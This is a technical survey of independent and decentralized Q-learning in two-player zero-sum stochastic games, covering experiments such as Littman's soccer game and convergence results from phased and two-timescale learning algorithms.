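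Each learner keeps a local Q-table, with step sizes divided by the probability of the action played, as in individual Q-learning. It also keeps an estimate of each state's value and a policy that moves gradually toward the action that looks best, with a 0.2% share of random play. The most either player could gain by switching to a best response fell below the limit set by the paper's theorem. With these settings, that limit is at most 0.1, compared with a maximum discounted total payoff of 5.

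The theorem requires the value estimates to move more slowly than the policies in the long run, but in the simulation they moved faster. At the end of the run, the value step was still more than four times the policy step, and with these formulas it would become the smaller of the two only after about 10^20 steps. The learners therefore converged under conditions the theorem doesn't cover. One likely reason is that the influence of a policy's past fades as the policy keeps moving toward a best response, much as exploration makes it fade for Geng and colleagues' learners.

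Donmez and colleagues ran the decentralized Q-learning of Sayin and colleagues on the same kind of game, and its gap fell to a similar level. But they computed that gap from the agents' average play, so the result doesn't show that the policies in use had stopped changing.

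## What have experiments with competing Q-learners found?

Tabular Q-learners that train against each other usually learn to beat a random player. Few experimenters have then frozen one of the learners and trained a new opponent against it. Littman did this in 1994, and his self-trained Q-learner never scored a goal against the new opponent.

### Littman's soccer game

Two players play on a 4 by 5 grid. On each turn, both choose among five actions (north, south, east, west or standing still), and the game carries out the two choices in random order. The player with the ball scores a point by carrying it into the goal, after which the players return to their starting squares and one of them, picked at random, gets the ball. If a player tries to move into the other's square, the move fails and the other player ends up with the ball, so a defender does best to stand where the attacker wants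 to go. The discount factor was 0.9.

The players occupy different squares and either may have the ball, so there are 20 × 19 × 2 = 760 states. A Q-learner's local table has 3,800 entries. Minimax-Q keeps a joint table of 19,000 entries and values each state by solving its stage game.

Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with Q-learning. With each algorithm, he trained one policy against a player that moved at random and the other against a second learner of the same kind. The learners made 20% of their moves at random, and the step size fell from 1 to 0.01 during training.

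He then froze the policies and tested each for 100,000 steps against three opponents. One moved at random, another followed simple hand-written rules for scoring and blocking, and the third was a challenger, a new Q-learner trained against the frozen policy being tested. Each step had a 10% chance of ending the game in a draw, which imitates discounting.

| Opponent | Minimax-Q, trained against random play | Minimax-Q, trained against its own kind | Q-learning, trained against random play | Q-learning, trained against its own kind |
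|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 99.3% of 6,500 | 99.3% of 7,200 | 99.4% of 11,300 | 99.5% of 8,600 |
| Hand-built player | 48.1% of 4,300 | 53.7% of 5,300 | 26.1% of 14,300 | 76.3% of 3,300 |
| Its own challenger | 35.0% of 4,300 | 37.5% of 4,400 | 0.0% of 5,500 | 0.0% of 1,200 |

(Each cell gives the share of completed games that the policy won and the number of completed games.)

The self-trained Q-learner had the best record against both the random player and the hand-built one, yet it lost every completed game against its challenger. Littman explains that Q-learning looks for deterministic policies, and every deterministic offense in this game has a perfect defense. If an attacker always moves south from a certain square, a defender that has learned this can always block it. In one position that Littman illustrates, the attacker can guarantee an opening only by choosing at random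 between standing still and moving south.

The hand-built player was a poor test of the two Q-learning policies. When Littman inspected them, he found that the self-trained one happened to have a perfect defense against that player, while the other had an unsuitable strategy. He thought a slightly different opponent would have reversed the result.

The percentages alone make the self-trained Q-learner look worse than it was. The numbers of completed games can't include draws, because a 10% chance of a draw at each step would produce about 10,000 draws in each test. So the self-trained Q-learner conceded about 1,200 goals to its challenger and scored none, while self-trained minimax-Q conceded about 2,750 and scored 1,650. Their goal deficits, 1,200 and 1,100, are almost the same because the Q-learner defended well. The Q-learner that had trained against random play did much worse, with a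 deficit of 5,500. Each of these deficits would be at least as large against a perfect opponent.

### Neither algorithm had converged

A converged minimax-Q policy would break even against any challenger, and neither of Littman's did. They also performed differently against the hand-built player, although minimax-Q should converge to an equally safe policy whatever opponent it trains against. Littman concluded that a million steps were not enough. Spread evenly, a million steps would update each entry in the joint table about 53 times, compared with about 263 times for the local table. In practice, the updates concentrate on the states that the training opponent lets the learner reach.

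Littman also warned that training two Q-learners at once has no mathematical justification and is prone to "locking up", in which both agents reach a mutual local maximum and stop learning too early. However, he noted that other researchers had used the approach with great success, and that it seemed to have worked in this case too.

His step sizes would have stopped the learning in any case. He shrank them by a constant factor at every step, so their sum is finite, which violates one of Watkins and Dayan's convergence conditions even for a single agent. If he had continued the same schedule forever, the remaining step sizes would have added up to about 1% of the sum of those already used.

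### The dispute over freezing a learner

In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019), Littman called his original work somewhat naive, with small experiments and no theoretical guarantees. At the time he could not prove that minimax-Q converged, but he later proved it with Csaba Szepesvári.

Critics asked why Littman froze the policies at all. An agent that is still learning can change its behavior when its opponent starts to exploit an action it plays too often, so it may not need a random policy. Littman accepted that separating training from testing was awkward, but he still thought it reasonable to want a good policy that no longer needs to learn.

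Littman's 1994 paper suggested looking for an opponent that could lead a Q-learner into a poor policy and then exploit it. *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (2025) studies such a case, in which a defender that uses independent Q-learning faces an attacker that knows how the defender learns.

Another criticism was that minimax-Q may visit only a small part of the state space in training, because an opponent in a zero-sum game has no reason to show it the whole game. It may then play extremely badly in the test. Littman considered this an important flaw and preferred R-max, a later algorithm that builds a model of the game from experience. R-max assumes that joint actions it has rarely tried earn the highest possible reward, so it either explores them or already earns close to the value of the game.

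### Attackers and defenders on small grids

Bab and Brafman (2008), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games*, compared minimax-Q and R-max with WoLF, Bowling and Veloso's algorithm that learns fast when it is losing. They did not include plain Q-learning. Of the algorithms compared, WoLF is the most similar to it, because it learns a local Q-table by the ordinary rule, but it also keeps a separate mixed policy that it shifts gradually toward the action with the highest Q-value.

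In one of their games, an attacker on a 3 by 3 grid tries to get past a defender to the right-hand column. When it succeeds, it receives 40 and the defender receives nothing. On all other moves, the attacker receives 15 and the defender 25. At equilibrium, the attacker averages about 21.36 per move, compared with about 16.25 when both play at random. Each run lasted 4 million rounds.

The table shows how the players behaved in the starting position after training against opponents of the same type. It combines actions that are equivalent in that position, and the R-max figures are for the version that counts a joint action as known after 50 tries.

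| Algorithm | Attacker moves up or down | Attacker moves right | Defender moves left | Defender moves right or stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 38% | 62% |
| R-max | 51% | 49% | 38% | 62% |
| WoLF | 56% | 43% | 31% | 60% |
| Minimax-Q | 71% | 29% | 38% | 62% |

R-max matched the equilibrium. Minimax-Q's defender also matched it, but its attacker did not, even after four times as many steps as in Littman's experiment. WoLF came fairly close, and Bab and Brafman attribute this partly to its smaller table.

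This is weaker evidence that WoLF converges than it seems. The attacker's average reward reached the equilibrium value within about 1.5 million rounds, but then oscillated around it while the players kept adjusting to each other. The policies in the table are averages, which can hide such cycles. Bab and Brafman also did not train challengers against the final policies.

In another of their games, learners that stop exploring too soon can settle on a poor policy. The attacker earns 100 for getting past the defender in the top row of a 5 by 2 grid, and the reward rises row by row to 200 at the bottom. With both players in the middle row, the equilibrium is for both to move down. WoLF's attacker did so 94% of the time. Minimax-Q's attacker moved up 65% of the time and its defender moved up 90% of the time, so both had settled on the wrong part of the board. One possible cause was that the tables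 started at zero although all the attacker's rewards were at least 90, so anything untried looked bad.

Results against a different algorithm were often worse. On the 3 by 3 grid, a minimax-Q attacker facing R-max did well at first, but its reward then fell to about 17 per move, close to the result of random play. Early on, R-max was exploring and let the attacker through even when the attacker played badly, which distorted minimax-Q's value estimates. By the time R-max had improved, minimax-Q was exploring too little and its step sizes were too small to correct them. The correct entries of a joint table don't depend on the opponent's policy, but the opponent still influences which entries receive data.

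WoLF did better against R-max. As defender in the 3 by 3 game, and in either role against some versions of R-max, it earned more than the equilibrium value until R-max caught up. When their rewards reached the equilibrium value, R-max played approximately its equilibrium policy, but WoLF had found a best response other than its own equilibrium policy, so an opponent that then changed its policy might have been able to exploit it. Bab and Brafman point out that an opponent that knew how WoLF works could play a decoy policy until WoLF was learning slowly, and then switch.

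### Q-learning in 600 one-state games

Plain Q-learning did very well in an experiment by Zawadzki and colleagues. They paired 11 algorithms in every combination on 600 one-state games from 13 families, for a total of 72,600 matches. Each match lasted 100,000 rounds, and they recorded the last 10,000. They scaled all payoffs to between 0 and 1.

Q-learning had the highest average reward, 0.714. A gradient-based algorithm that must be given an equilibrium of the game in advance came next with 0.710, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both did significantly better than every other algorithm, and random play averaged 0.480. Q-learning was best or tied for best in 10 of the 13 families. It also had the lowest regret, averaging 0.008 per round, and had zero regret in 89.5% of its runs.

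Minimax-Q did badly in the same experiment. Some other algorithm had a higher average reward than minimax-Q against every possible opponent. Minimax-Q is mainly meant to earn at least the amount that a player can guarantee itself, but it fell short of that amount in 28.9% of its runs, compared with 1.8% for Q-learning. Zawadzki and colleagues suggest that minimax-Q had trouble learning the payoffs accurately, especially when playing against itself, because cautious play tries too few combinations of actions. Minimax-Q had the same weakness in soccer and the grid games.

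These results don't contradict Littman's, because the two experiments measured different things. Zawadzki and colleagues measured what each algorithm earned against the other ten and itself, and they never trained a new opponent against a frozen policy. Most of their games were also not zero-sum. They included the Traveler's Dilemma, in which the only equilibrium is one of the worst outcomes, and dispersion games, in which both players gain by choosing different actions. In games like these, the worst case that minimax-Q prepares for may never happen, and a deterministic policy may be enough.

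Q-learning may also have done well because it had only three parameters, which were easy to set, while several of the other algorithms had many. Zawadzki and colleagues mostly used published settings for those algorithms and acknowledged that some might have done considerably better with tuning. The experiment shows that plain Q-learning is a strong baseline in many kinds of repeated games, but it doesn't show that Q-learning finds an equilibrium when the two players' interests are opposed.

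### Predators and prey

In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) trained two predators and two prey on the same grid, with all four learning at once for 200,000 episodes. An episode ended after two captures or 200 steps. In the version closest to plain independent Q-learning, each agent had its own table, indexed by the positions of all four. The step size stayed at 0.25, and the share of random moves fell from 100% to 10%.

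The predator and prey learners on a 5 by 5 grid had converged by the usual measures. Average capture time changed by at most 1.3 steps over the last 10,000 episodes. Trained prey survived 2.4 to 6 times as long against random predators as random prey did, and trained predators caught random prey 1.8 to 2.9 times as fast as random predators did.

Atif and colleagues then froze the predators and trained new prey against them for 100,000 episodes. When the agents' stamina was unlimited, the new prey lasted 10.7 to 47.3 steps longer than the original ones. The level learning curves were therefore not evidence that the original prey were playing a best response, and the frozen predators could be exploited. When stamina was limited, or the grid was 8 by 8, the new prey were still improving when training ended, so the test was inconclusive. The experiment didn't train new predators, so it doesn't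 show how vulnerable the original prey were.

On the larger grid, which has about 11.3 million possible states compared with the smaller grid's 280,000, the agents reached only about half of the states. In 51% to 82% of state visits, independent predators had never tried the action that their table rated highest. The tables started at zero and most rewards were negative, so untried actions looked best, the opposite of the situation in Bab and Brafman's game.

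Many of these untried actions had the same value, so the tie-breaking rule determined what the agents did. Atif and colleagues compared independent learners with teams that shared one table. The independent learners made captures sooner in five of six settings when they always took the first action on the list and the teams broke ties at random, but the teams made captures sooner in five of six when both broke ties at random. The agents had also beaten random opponents on this grid, so testing against random opponents could not reveal the problem.

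*Reinforcement Learning* describes a smaller test with a trained exploiter on two Markov games with randomly drawn rewards and transitions. Plain self-play, without neural networks, was far more exploitable than two methods that compute an equilibrium of each stage game as they learn.

### An eavesdropper and a detector

Bagunu (2026), in *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution*, applied tabular learning to BB84, a protocol in which two parties create a secret key by sending quantum signals. An eavesdropper who measures the signals introduces errors, and the parties normally abort if the error rate reaches about 11%. In Bagunu's simulation, the eavesdropper learned when to intercept a signal, and the detector learned which of five error rates between 8% and 12% to use as its threshold for aborting.

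Bagunu trained the eavesdropper and the detector in turns, freezing one while the other learned for 10,000 episodes. In each round, a new eavesdropper trained against the latest detector, and Bagunu recorded how often the detector caught it. The main experiment ran for five rounds with three learning rules for the eavesdropper: Q-learning, SARSA and double Q-learning, a variant that corrects Q-learning's tendency to overestimate values.

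With 3% background noise in the channel, the detection rate did not settle in any of 15 runs. With 1% noise, detectors caught the fresh eavesdroppers only 15.3% of the time on average. With 5% noise, they caught 92.5%, but the ordinary fixed threshold did about as well, so the high rate was due to the noise rather than the learning.

Bagunu extended five of the cases to 20 rounds and compared the swings in the detection rate with the spread across five new eavesdroppers trained against a single frozen detector.

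| Eavesdropper's learning rule | Channel noise | Eavesdropper's step size | Swing, first 10 rounds | Swing, last 10 rounds | Spread against a frozen detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1% | 0.5 | 13.4 | 15.8 | 38.6 |
| Q-learning | 3% | 0.5 | 26.5 | 26.6 | 25.4 |
| SARSA | 3% | 0.1 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 8.3 |
| Double Q-learning | 1% | 0.5 | 30.7 | 30.9 | 23.6 |
| Double Q-learning | 3% | 0.5 | 27.5 | 27.0 | 35.5 |

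(Swings and spreads are standard deviations of the detection rate, in percentage points.)

The swings did not shrink, so play had not settled. But in the four cases with a step size of 0.5, retraining against an unchanged detector gave results that varied by a similar amount or more. Most of the movement may have come from unreliable training, not from the two learners adapting to each other. The large step size is a likely cause, since each update replaces half of the old Q-table entry, and the eavesdropper loses 50 points when caught while other rewards are at most 2.

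The swings were about twice the retraining spread only in the SARSA case, with a step size of 0.1, and that spread comes from only five eavesdroppers. At 3% noise, rounds that went well for the detector also tended to be followed by rounds that went well for the eavesdropper, under all three learning rules. This suggests that the two learners were chasing each other to some extent, but at 1% noise the sequence looked random.

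Bagunu's measure is also not a duality gap, because the two agents' rewards don't add up to a constant and a fresh eavesdropper tests only the detector. *When Routes Run Out* (2026), a study of attacks on quantum networks, does compute the gap, because it models each network as a one-state zero-sum game with a known payoff matrix. However, its learners use Exp3, an algorithm with regret guarantees, instead of Q-learning. The study also reports the gap only for their average strategies, so it doesn't show whether the strategies in use had settled.

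## Does it help to hold policies fixed while learning?

If both agents keep their policies fixed for long enough, each faces an ordinary decision process, and the convergence proof for single-agent Q-learning applies. The agents can then revise their policies and repeat. This removes the non-stationarity within each period, but whether the revisions lead to an equilibrium depends on the game.

The simplest way to hold policies fixed is alternating training. One agent's policy stays fixed while the other trains until it has roughly a best response, and then they swap roles, as Bagunu's eavesdropper and detector did. The agents must agree on whose turn it is. *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) uses chance instead of agreed turns. Its agents are independent learners and don't need to know that another agent exists.

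### Learning in phases

Arslan and Yüksel divide time into long phases. Each agent starts a phase with a deterministic policy, its baseline, and then does the following:

1. Throughout the phase, it plays the baseline except on a small random share of moves, and updates a local Q-table by the ordinary rule. Its step sizes start afresh in each phase, so earlier phases don't slow it down.
2. At the end of the phase, it finds all deterministic policies whose action in every state is within a small tolerance of the best entry.
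3. If the baseline is among them, it keeps the baseline.
4. Otherwise, it still keeps the baseline with some fixed probability, called inertia. If it doesn't, it picks one of the policies from step 2 at random.

The tolerance must be smaller than the smallest nonzero difference between two correct Q-values in the same state, so that only true best responses qualify when the table is accurate. Exploration must also be rare, because each agent learns against an opponent that sometimes moves at random, and too much randomness could change which action is best.

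Inertia stops the agents from overreacting to each other. Suppose both score 1 if their coins match, and one starts with heads and the other with tails. Without inertia, both switch after every phase and never match. With inertia, each independently keeps its old policy half the time, so exactly one of them switches with probability 1/2, and they match after two phases on average.

### The best-response graph

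With accurate Q-tables, the agents' revisions are moves on a graph whose nodes are pairs of deterministic policies. An arrow leads from one pair to another if a single agent can get there by switching from a policy that is not a best response to one that is. A pair with no outgoing arrows is a deterministic equilibrium.

Arslan and Yüksel call a game weakly acyclic if every pair has a path of arrows to an equilibrium, even if the graph also contains cycles. Games in which all agents share the same rewards are weakly acyclic, and so are games that players can solve by repeatedly discarding dominated actions.

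Convergence depends on this property because the agents follow any given path with positive probability. Suppose inertia is 1/2, every best response is unique, and an equilibrium is never more than three switches away. In each phase, the agent whose turn it is on the path switches and the other keeps its policy with probability at least 1/4, so the agents reach equilibrium within three phases with probability at least 1/64. If they leave the path, another path leads to equilibrium from wherever they are. Once they reach an equilibrium, they leave it only if one of them learns inaccurate Q-values.

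The phases must therefore be long enough to make errors rare compared with successful moves to equilibrium. If errors spoil one in every 1,000 blocks of three phases, the agents are at equilibrium at least 94% of the time in the long run, by Arslan and Yüksel's bound. They proved that sufficiently long phases bring this share as close to 100% as desired, and that the policies converge with probability 1 if the phases lengthen fast enough.

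They tested the algorithm on a Prisoner's Dilemma with two states that record, with some error, whether both players have just cooperated. They ran 1,000 policy updates from each of the 16 starting pairs of policies and compared the learners with agents that always knew their exact best responses.

| Steps per phase | Share of updates at an equilibrium | Share of updates matching the exact agents |
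|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 13% |
| 50 | 78% | 62% |
| 100 | 93% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 69% |
| 50,000 | 99.8% | 97% |

The game has one equilibrium with cooperation and one without. The last column probably lags behind because early errors led the learners to a different equilibrium from the one the exact agents reached.

### Matching pennies has no exit

In matching pennies, the best responses form the same loop that epsilon-greedy Q-learners follow. From each of the four pairs of deterministic policies, the only best-response move is for the losing player to switch sides, so none of these pairs is an equilibrium and the loop never ends.

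Longer phases don't help, because the agents already learn their Q-values correctly. Inertia of 1/2 slows the cycle to eight phases on average but doesn't stop it. The duality gap of the baseline policies stays at its maximum of 2, and only their time average converges. Two-state matching pennies has no deterministic equilibrium either, so Arslan and Yüksel's theorem doesn't apply there.

This kind of cycling is common in adversarial games, and *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (2024) gives it as a reason to look for alternatives to best responses. *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* (2011) points out that any game that is not weakly acyclic has at least one starting point from which best responses never settle.

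### A deterministic equilibrium is not enough

Take rock-paper-scissors, where the reward is 1 for a win and -1 for a loss. Add a fourth action that beats each of the other three by 0.1 and ties with itself. An agent can guarantee itself at least 0 only by always playing the fourth action, so the only equilibrium is for both agents to play it.

Best responses starting from rock against paper never get there:

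| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1's payoff | Next switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Paper | −1 | Agent 1 to scissors |
| Scissors | Paper | 1 | Agent 2 to rock |
| Scissors | Rock | −1 | Agent 1 to paper |
| Paper | Rock | 1 | Agent 2 to scissors |
| Paper | Scissors | −1 | Agent 1 to rock |
| Rock | Scissors | 1 | Agent 2 to paper, which restarts the cycle |

The losing agent could earn 0.1 from the fourth action, but another action earns 1, so the fourth is never its best response. The three pairs in which both agents play the same original action also lead into this cycle, so nine of the 16 pairs have no path to the equilibrium. Averaging the policies over the cycle doesn't give the equilibrium here, although it does in matching pennies. Each agent plays rock, paper and scissors equally often over the cycle, and the fourth action earns 0.1 against that mixture, so the averaged policies have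 a gap of 0.2.

Agents can escape if they accept improvements that aren't best responses. In a second algorithm by Arslan and Yüksel, each agent spends a phase learning the values of its baseline policy and a randomly chosen alternative. It may switch if the alternative is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. When agent 1 loses with rock against paper, it may try the fourth action and earn 0.1 instead of −1. Agent 2 then loses 0.1 per round until it tries the fourth action too.

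The same reasoning covers every one-state zero-sum game with a strict deterministic equilibrium, where any player that deviates loses something. Away from equilibrium, some player can always improve by switching to its equilibrium action, and the other can then improve by doing the same. This argument fails with several states, because the equilibrium policy may raise an agent's value in one state and lower it in another. Trying random alternative policies also becomes impractical in large games, because there are too many of them. Each player in Littman's soccer game has 5^760 deterministic policies, or about 10^531.

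*Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues, 2024) goes further and lets an agent that isn't playing a best response switch to any deterministic policy, even a worse one. This helps in games where improving moves alone would keep the agents in a cycle. The paper shows that agents can reach equilibrium this way in any two-player game with a strict deterministic equilibrium. The method still fails in matching pennies, because that game has no deterministic equilibrium.

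*Paths to Equilibrium in Games* reports that a path to equilibrium exists in every two-player game if the agents may also choose mixed policies at random. In matching pennies, suppose both players always show heads. The losing player may switch to showing heads 30% of the time. Neither player is then playing a best response, so both may switch to showing heads half the time, which is the equilibrium. But they have to find it by chance. If each agent in the two-state game draws its probability of heads in each state uniformly, all four probabilities land within 0.05 of one half in only one of 10,000 joint draws on average.

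### Softer updates

Arslan and Yüksel's agents switch abruptly to a new policy. In *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026), agents adapt gradually and can explore at any fixed rate. Each agent keeps two Q-tables. During a batch of steps, it plays epsilon-greedy from a fixed acting table and updates a valuation table. At the end of the batch, it leaves the acting table unchanged with probability equal to its inertia. Otherwise, it moves every entry a fraction α of the way toward the valuation table.

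The valuation table uses Expected SARSA, whose target contains the next state's average value under the agent's own epsilon-greedy policy instead of the highest entry for that state. The agent therefore learns what its actions are worth given that it will keep exploring, so exploration no longer has to be rare.

Martucci and colleagues proved that with long enough batches, the agents are at equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired. The theorem assumes that no two actions in a state have the same correct value. It also redefines equilibrium and weak acyclicity for epsilon-greedy policies, so the agents converge to policies that are best responses only among those with the same exploration rate. The duality gap is computed with best responses among all policies, so it may not be zero.

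The proof guarantees very little about speed. If the acting table starts up to 20 away from its target and must come within 0.5 of it, this can take 36 updates with α at 0.1. The proof relies on the first agent updating all 36 times while the other keeps its table unchanged. With inertia of 1/2, the probability of this is about 1 in 5 × 10^21. The agents presumably converge through more likely sequences of updates.

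Softer updates can also change which equilibrium the agents reach. In simulations of a Prisoner's Dilemma that used exact values instead of sampled rewards, a small α raised the share of runs ending in the cooperative equilibrium from a quarter to roughly 60% for some payoffs. For other payoffs, the theory predicts a shift toward defection. Which equilibrium the agents reach matters less in a zero-sum game, where all equilibria have the same value.

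### Which adversarial games are covered?

Weak acyclicity requires a deterministic equilibrium, which rules out many games with simultaneous moves. Arslan and Yüksel note that their class includes some zero-sum games. One example is a turn-based game in which every play lasts the same number of moves and then starts again. The last mover's best action in each final position doesn't depend on the opponent's policy, so its first best response is optimal in those positions. The other player's next best response is then optimal in the positions one move earlier, and so on back to the start.

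The exploration rate can also change the graph. In the four-action game, suppose agent 2 plays rock except on a share ε of its moves, when it picks uniformly among all four actions. Paper earns agent 1 more than the fourth action only if ε is below 0.9. Above 0.9, the fourth action is the best response to everything, and the agents can reach the equilibrium, but they move at random more than 90% of the time.

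Two-state matching pennies has no epsilon-greedy equilibrium at any exploration rate below 100%. At such an equilibrium, agent 2 would play a best response in both states and win equally often in each. The two states would then be worth the same to agent 1, so it would gain by switching sides in either state. Softer updates therefore don't solve the problem of mixed equilibria.

### Agents without a shared clock

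The agents must also agree on when each phase begins and ends. If one agent revises its policy during another's phase, the other agent's data come from two different opponent policies. Shrinking step sizes make this worse by giving the old data too much weight. Sayin and colleagues criticize the need to agree on phases as a form of coordination, and their own method works without freezing policies.

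Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2023), in *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning*, dropped the shared schedule and used constant step sizes. Without the schedule, inertia provides stretches in which no agent changes policy. They proved that play reaches equilibrium with high probability in weakly acyclic games if the step sizes are small enough and the phases long enough. Agents may choose different phase lengths, but the longest can be at most a fixed multiple of the shortest. Otherwise, an agent with short phases could keep disrupting one with long phases.

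They ran 500 trials on a game with two players, two states and two actions each. Each phase lasted a random number of steps between 5,000 and 15,000, with 5% exploration and a step size of 0.08. The share of trials at equilibrium rose from 26% at the start to 73% after 20,000 steps and 98% after 40,000. Phases need to be this long partly because the agents rarely try the actions they don't favor. If the game spends half its time in each state, such an action gets only about 60 updates in 5,000 steps.

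In this game, the players' incentives were largely aligned, so both benefited from following the procedure. An adversary has a reason to deviate from it. For example, if an agent in matching pennies freezes its policy for 1,000 rounds with 10% exploration, an opponent that works out the policy within 100 rounds can win 95% of the remaining 900.

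## Can both agents learn at once with a guarantee of convergence?

The phased methods with convergence guarantees, in which agents hold their policies fixed during each phase, work only where deterministic policies form an equilibrium. Sayin and colleagues' decentralized Q-learning lets both agents change their policies at every step, but each agent updates its estimates of the states' values much more slowly. With this two-timescale learning, each agent faces nearly the same stage game for long enough to learn how to play it. Sayin and colleagues proved that two such agents converge in zero-sum Markov games, including games that require random play, although some simple games don't meet all the conditions of the proof.

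### The algorithm

Each agent keeps a local Q-table and, for every state, a separate value estimate v̂(s) and a visit count. It sees the state and its own rewards, but not the opponent's actions or rewards. It doesn't need to know that the game is zero-sum, or even that it has an opponent. It must know a bound R on the size of the rewards. Every policy's value then lies between −D and D, where D = R/(1−γ), and the agent's estimates must start in that range.

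On its cth visit to state s, the agent does the following:

1. It picks action a with probability π(a|s), which is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/T_c). T_c is the temperature for that visit.
2. It moves its value estimate toward the average entry under this policy: v̂(s) ← v̂(s) + β_c [ Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a) − v̂(s) ].
3. Once it sees the next state s', it updates the entry for the action it played: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + min{1, α_c/π(a|s)} [ r + γ v̂(s') − Q(s,a) ].

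The step size β_c shrinks faster than α_c. Dividing by π(a|s), a rule from Leslie and Collins, makes all the entries for a state move at the same average rate. The cap of 1 keeps every estimate between −D and D.

| | Plain independent Q-learning | Decentralized Q-learning | Problem the change addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step for the played action | α | α divided by the action's probability, at most 1 | Entries for rarely played actions lag behind |
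| Choice of action | Usually epsilon-greedy | Softmax | The policy jumps when two entries are nearly tied |
| Exploration over time | Often a fixed rate | Temperature falls slowly | A fixed temperature leaves a gap from the Nash equilibrium |
| Value of the next state | Highest entry for that state | Separate estimate that changes slowly | Stage games shift while the agents learn them |

The extra memory is small. In Littman's soccer game, an agent would need 760 value estimates and 760 visit counts in addition to the 3,800 entries of its local Q-table.

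### One update by hand

For example, two agents play matching pennies with two states, payoffs of +1/2 and −1/2, and γ = 0.95. Agent 1 is in state A for the 100th time. Its Q-values there are 0.3 for heads and 1.0 for tails, so at temperature 0.5 it plays heads with probability 0.198. It estimates the value of A as 0.5 and of B as 0.6. At c = 100, the step sizes α_c = c^−0.9 and β_c = 1/c are 0.0158 and 0.01.

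The average entry in A under this policy is 0.198 × 0.3 + 0.802 × 1.0 = 0.862. The value estimate for A therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.5036.

Suppose both agents play heads. Agent 1 receives 0.5 and the game moves to B, so the target is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 1.07. The step size is 0.0158/0.198 = 0.080, and the entry for heads rises from 0.3 to 0.362. At the same temperature, agent 1 would now play heads 21.8% of the time in A.

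A plain Q-learner would use its highest entry in B instead of the value estimate. If that entry were 0.9, the target would be 1.355, and with a step of 0.0158 the entry for heads would rise only to 0.317. The difference is bigger when the entries in B change. If a lucky streak raised the highest entry there from 0.9 to 1.4, the plain Q-learner's target for heads in A would immediately rise by 0.475. With a step size of 0.01, the same streak would add only about 0.005 to the next update of the separate estimate for B.

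### Step sizes and visit counts

The fast step sizes must meet Watkins and Dayan's conditions. The slow ones must shrink to zero but have an infinite sum. For example, α_c = c^−p and β_c = c^−q work if 0.5 < p < q ≤ 1.

With exponents of 0.9 and 1, the two speeds separate very slowly. The value step is half the Q-step after 1,000 visits and a quarter of it after a million, and it doesn't fall to 1% of the Q-step until 10^20 visits. Exponents of 0.6 and 1 would bring the ratio down to 0.4% after a million visits, but the Q-step would then be 63 times as large as with 0.9, which leaves more noise in the table.

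Because each state has its own visit count, it isn't enough for β_c/α_c to go to zero. If the agents have visited A a million times and B only 1,000 times, the step for B's value estimate is 0.001 and the step for the Q-values in A is 0.000004. The value estimate, which should change more slowly, then has a step 250 times as large. Sayin and colleagues therefore require the value step for one state to become negligible compared with the Q-step for any other, as long as the first state has had at least some fixed fraction of the other's visits. The exponents above meet this condition, but the game must also keep bringing the agents back to every state.

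### Reaching every state

The guarantee can fail if the game has an absorbing state, which it can never leave. In Raghavan's example, the game moves permanently to state 2 as soon as the two players' choices differ. Two learners that start by choosing each action with equal probability would see state 1 only twice on average. Once the game left state 1, their estimates for it would never change, however wrong they were. Restarting the game regularly should fix this in practice, but the theorem is about a single unbroken run.

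Sayin and colleagues use two versions of the condition. The weaker version requires that some sequence of actions lead from any state to any other with positive probability. This is enough if the temperature never falls below some positive level, because softmax agents then keep trying every sequence. The stronger version requires a positive chance of reaching every state within a fixed number of steps, whatever the players do. Their proof requires this version when the temperature falls to zero, because the agents could stop playing the actions that lead to some states.

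Two-state matching pennies meets only the weaker condition, because the game stays in the same state while agent 1 plays tails. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this game when the temperature falls to zero. The theorem would cover it if the next state were picked at random 1% of the time, regardless of agent 1's action. Littman's soccer game also fails the stronger condition, because two players who always stand still never leave their squares.

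### Two temperature schedules

If the temperature has a positive limit T_∞, it can fall quickly. Sayin and colleagues suggest, for example, the schedule T_c = T_1/c + (1 − 1/c)T_∞, which starts at T_1 and approaches T_∞ at rate 1/c.

If the temperature goes to zero, it has to fall far more slowly. With n actions, softmax gives the least likely one a probability of at least exp(−2D/T)/n, so dividing by that probability can enlarge a step by a factor of up to n·exp(2D/T). The squares of these enlarged steps must still have a finite sum. Sayin and colleagues let the inverse of the temperature grow with the logarithm of the visit count:

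1/T_c = 1/T_1 + (pρ/4D) ln c,

where p is the exponent of the fast step size and ρ is a constant between 0 and 2 − 1/p. The enlargement factor then grows no faster than a small power of c.

The schedule lowers the temperature more slowly as the discount factor rises, because D = R/(1−γ). For p = 0.9, ρ = 0.7 and D = 10, as in two-state matching pennies, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 would take about 10^248 visits to each state. An agent can start at a low temperature, but the schedule will hardly lower it any further.

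### What the theorem guarantees

Sayin and colleagues proved that if both agents use the algorithm and the step sizes meet the conditions above, the following holds with probability 1.

| | Weaker reachability condition, temperature falls to T_∞ > 0 | Stronger reachability condition, temperature falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Value estimates | End up within T_∞ ξ g of the equilibrium values | Converge to the equilibrium values |
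| Each player's possible gain against the other's averaged policy | Ends up at most T_∞ ξ h | Goes to 0 |

Here ξ is the logarithm of the number of joint actions, in whichever state has the most, and

g = [2 + λ(1−γ)] / [(1−λγ)(1−γ)]

h = [4γg + 2(1+λ)/(1−λγ)] / (1−γ),

where λ can be any number between 1 and 1/γ. Values close to 1 give the tightest bounds.

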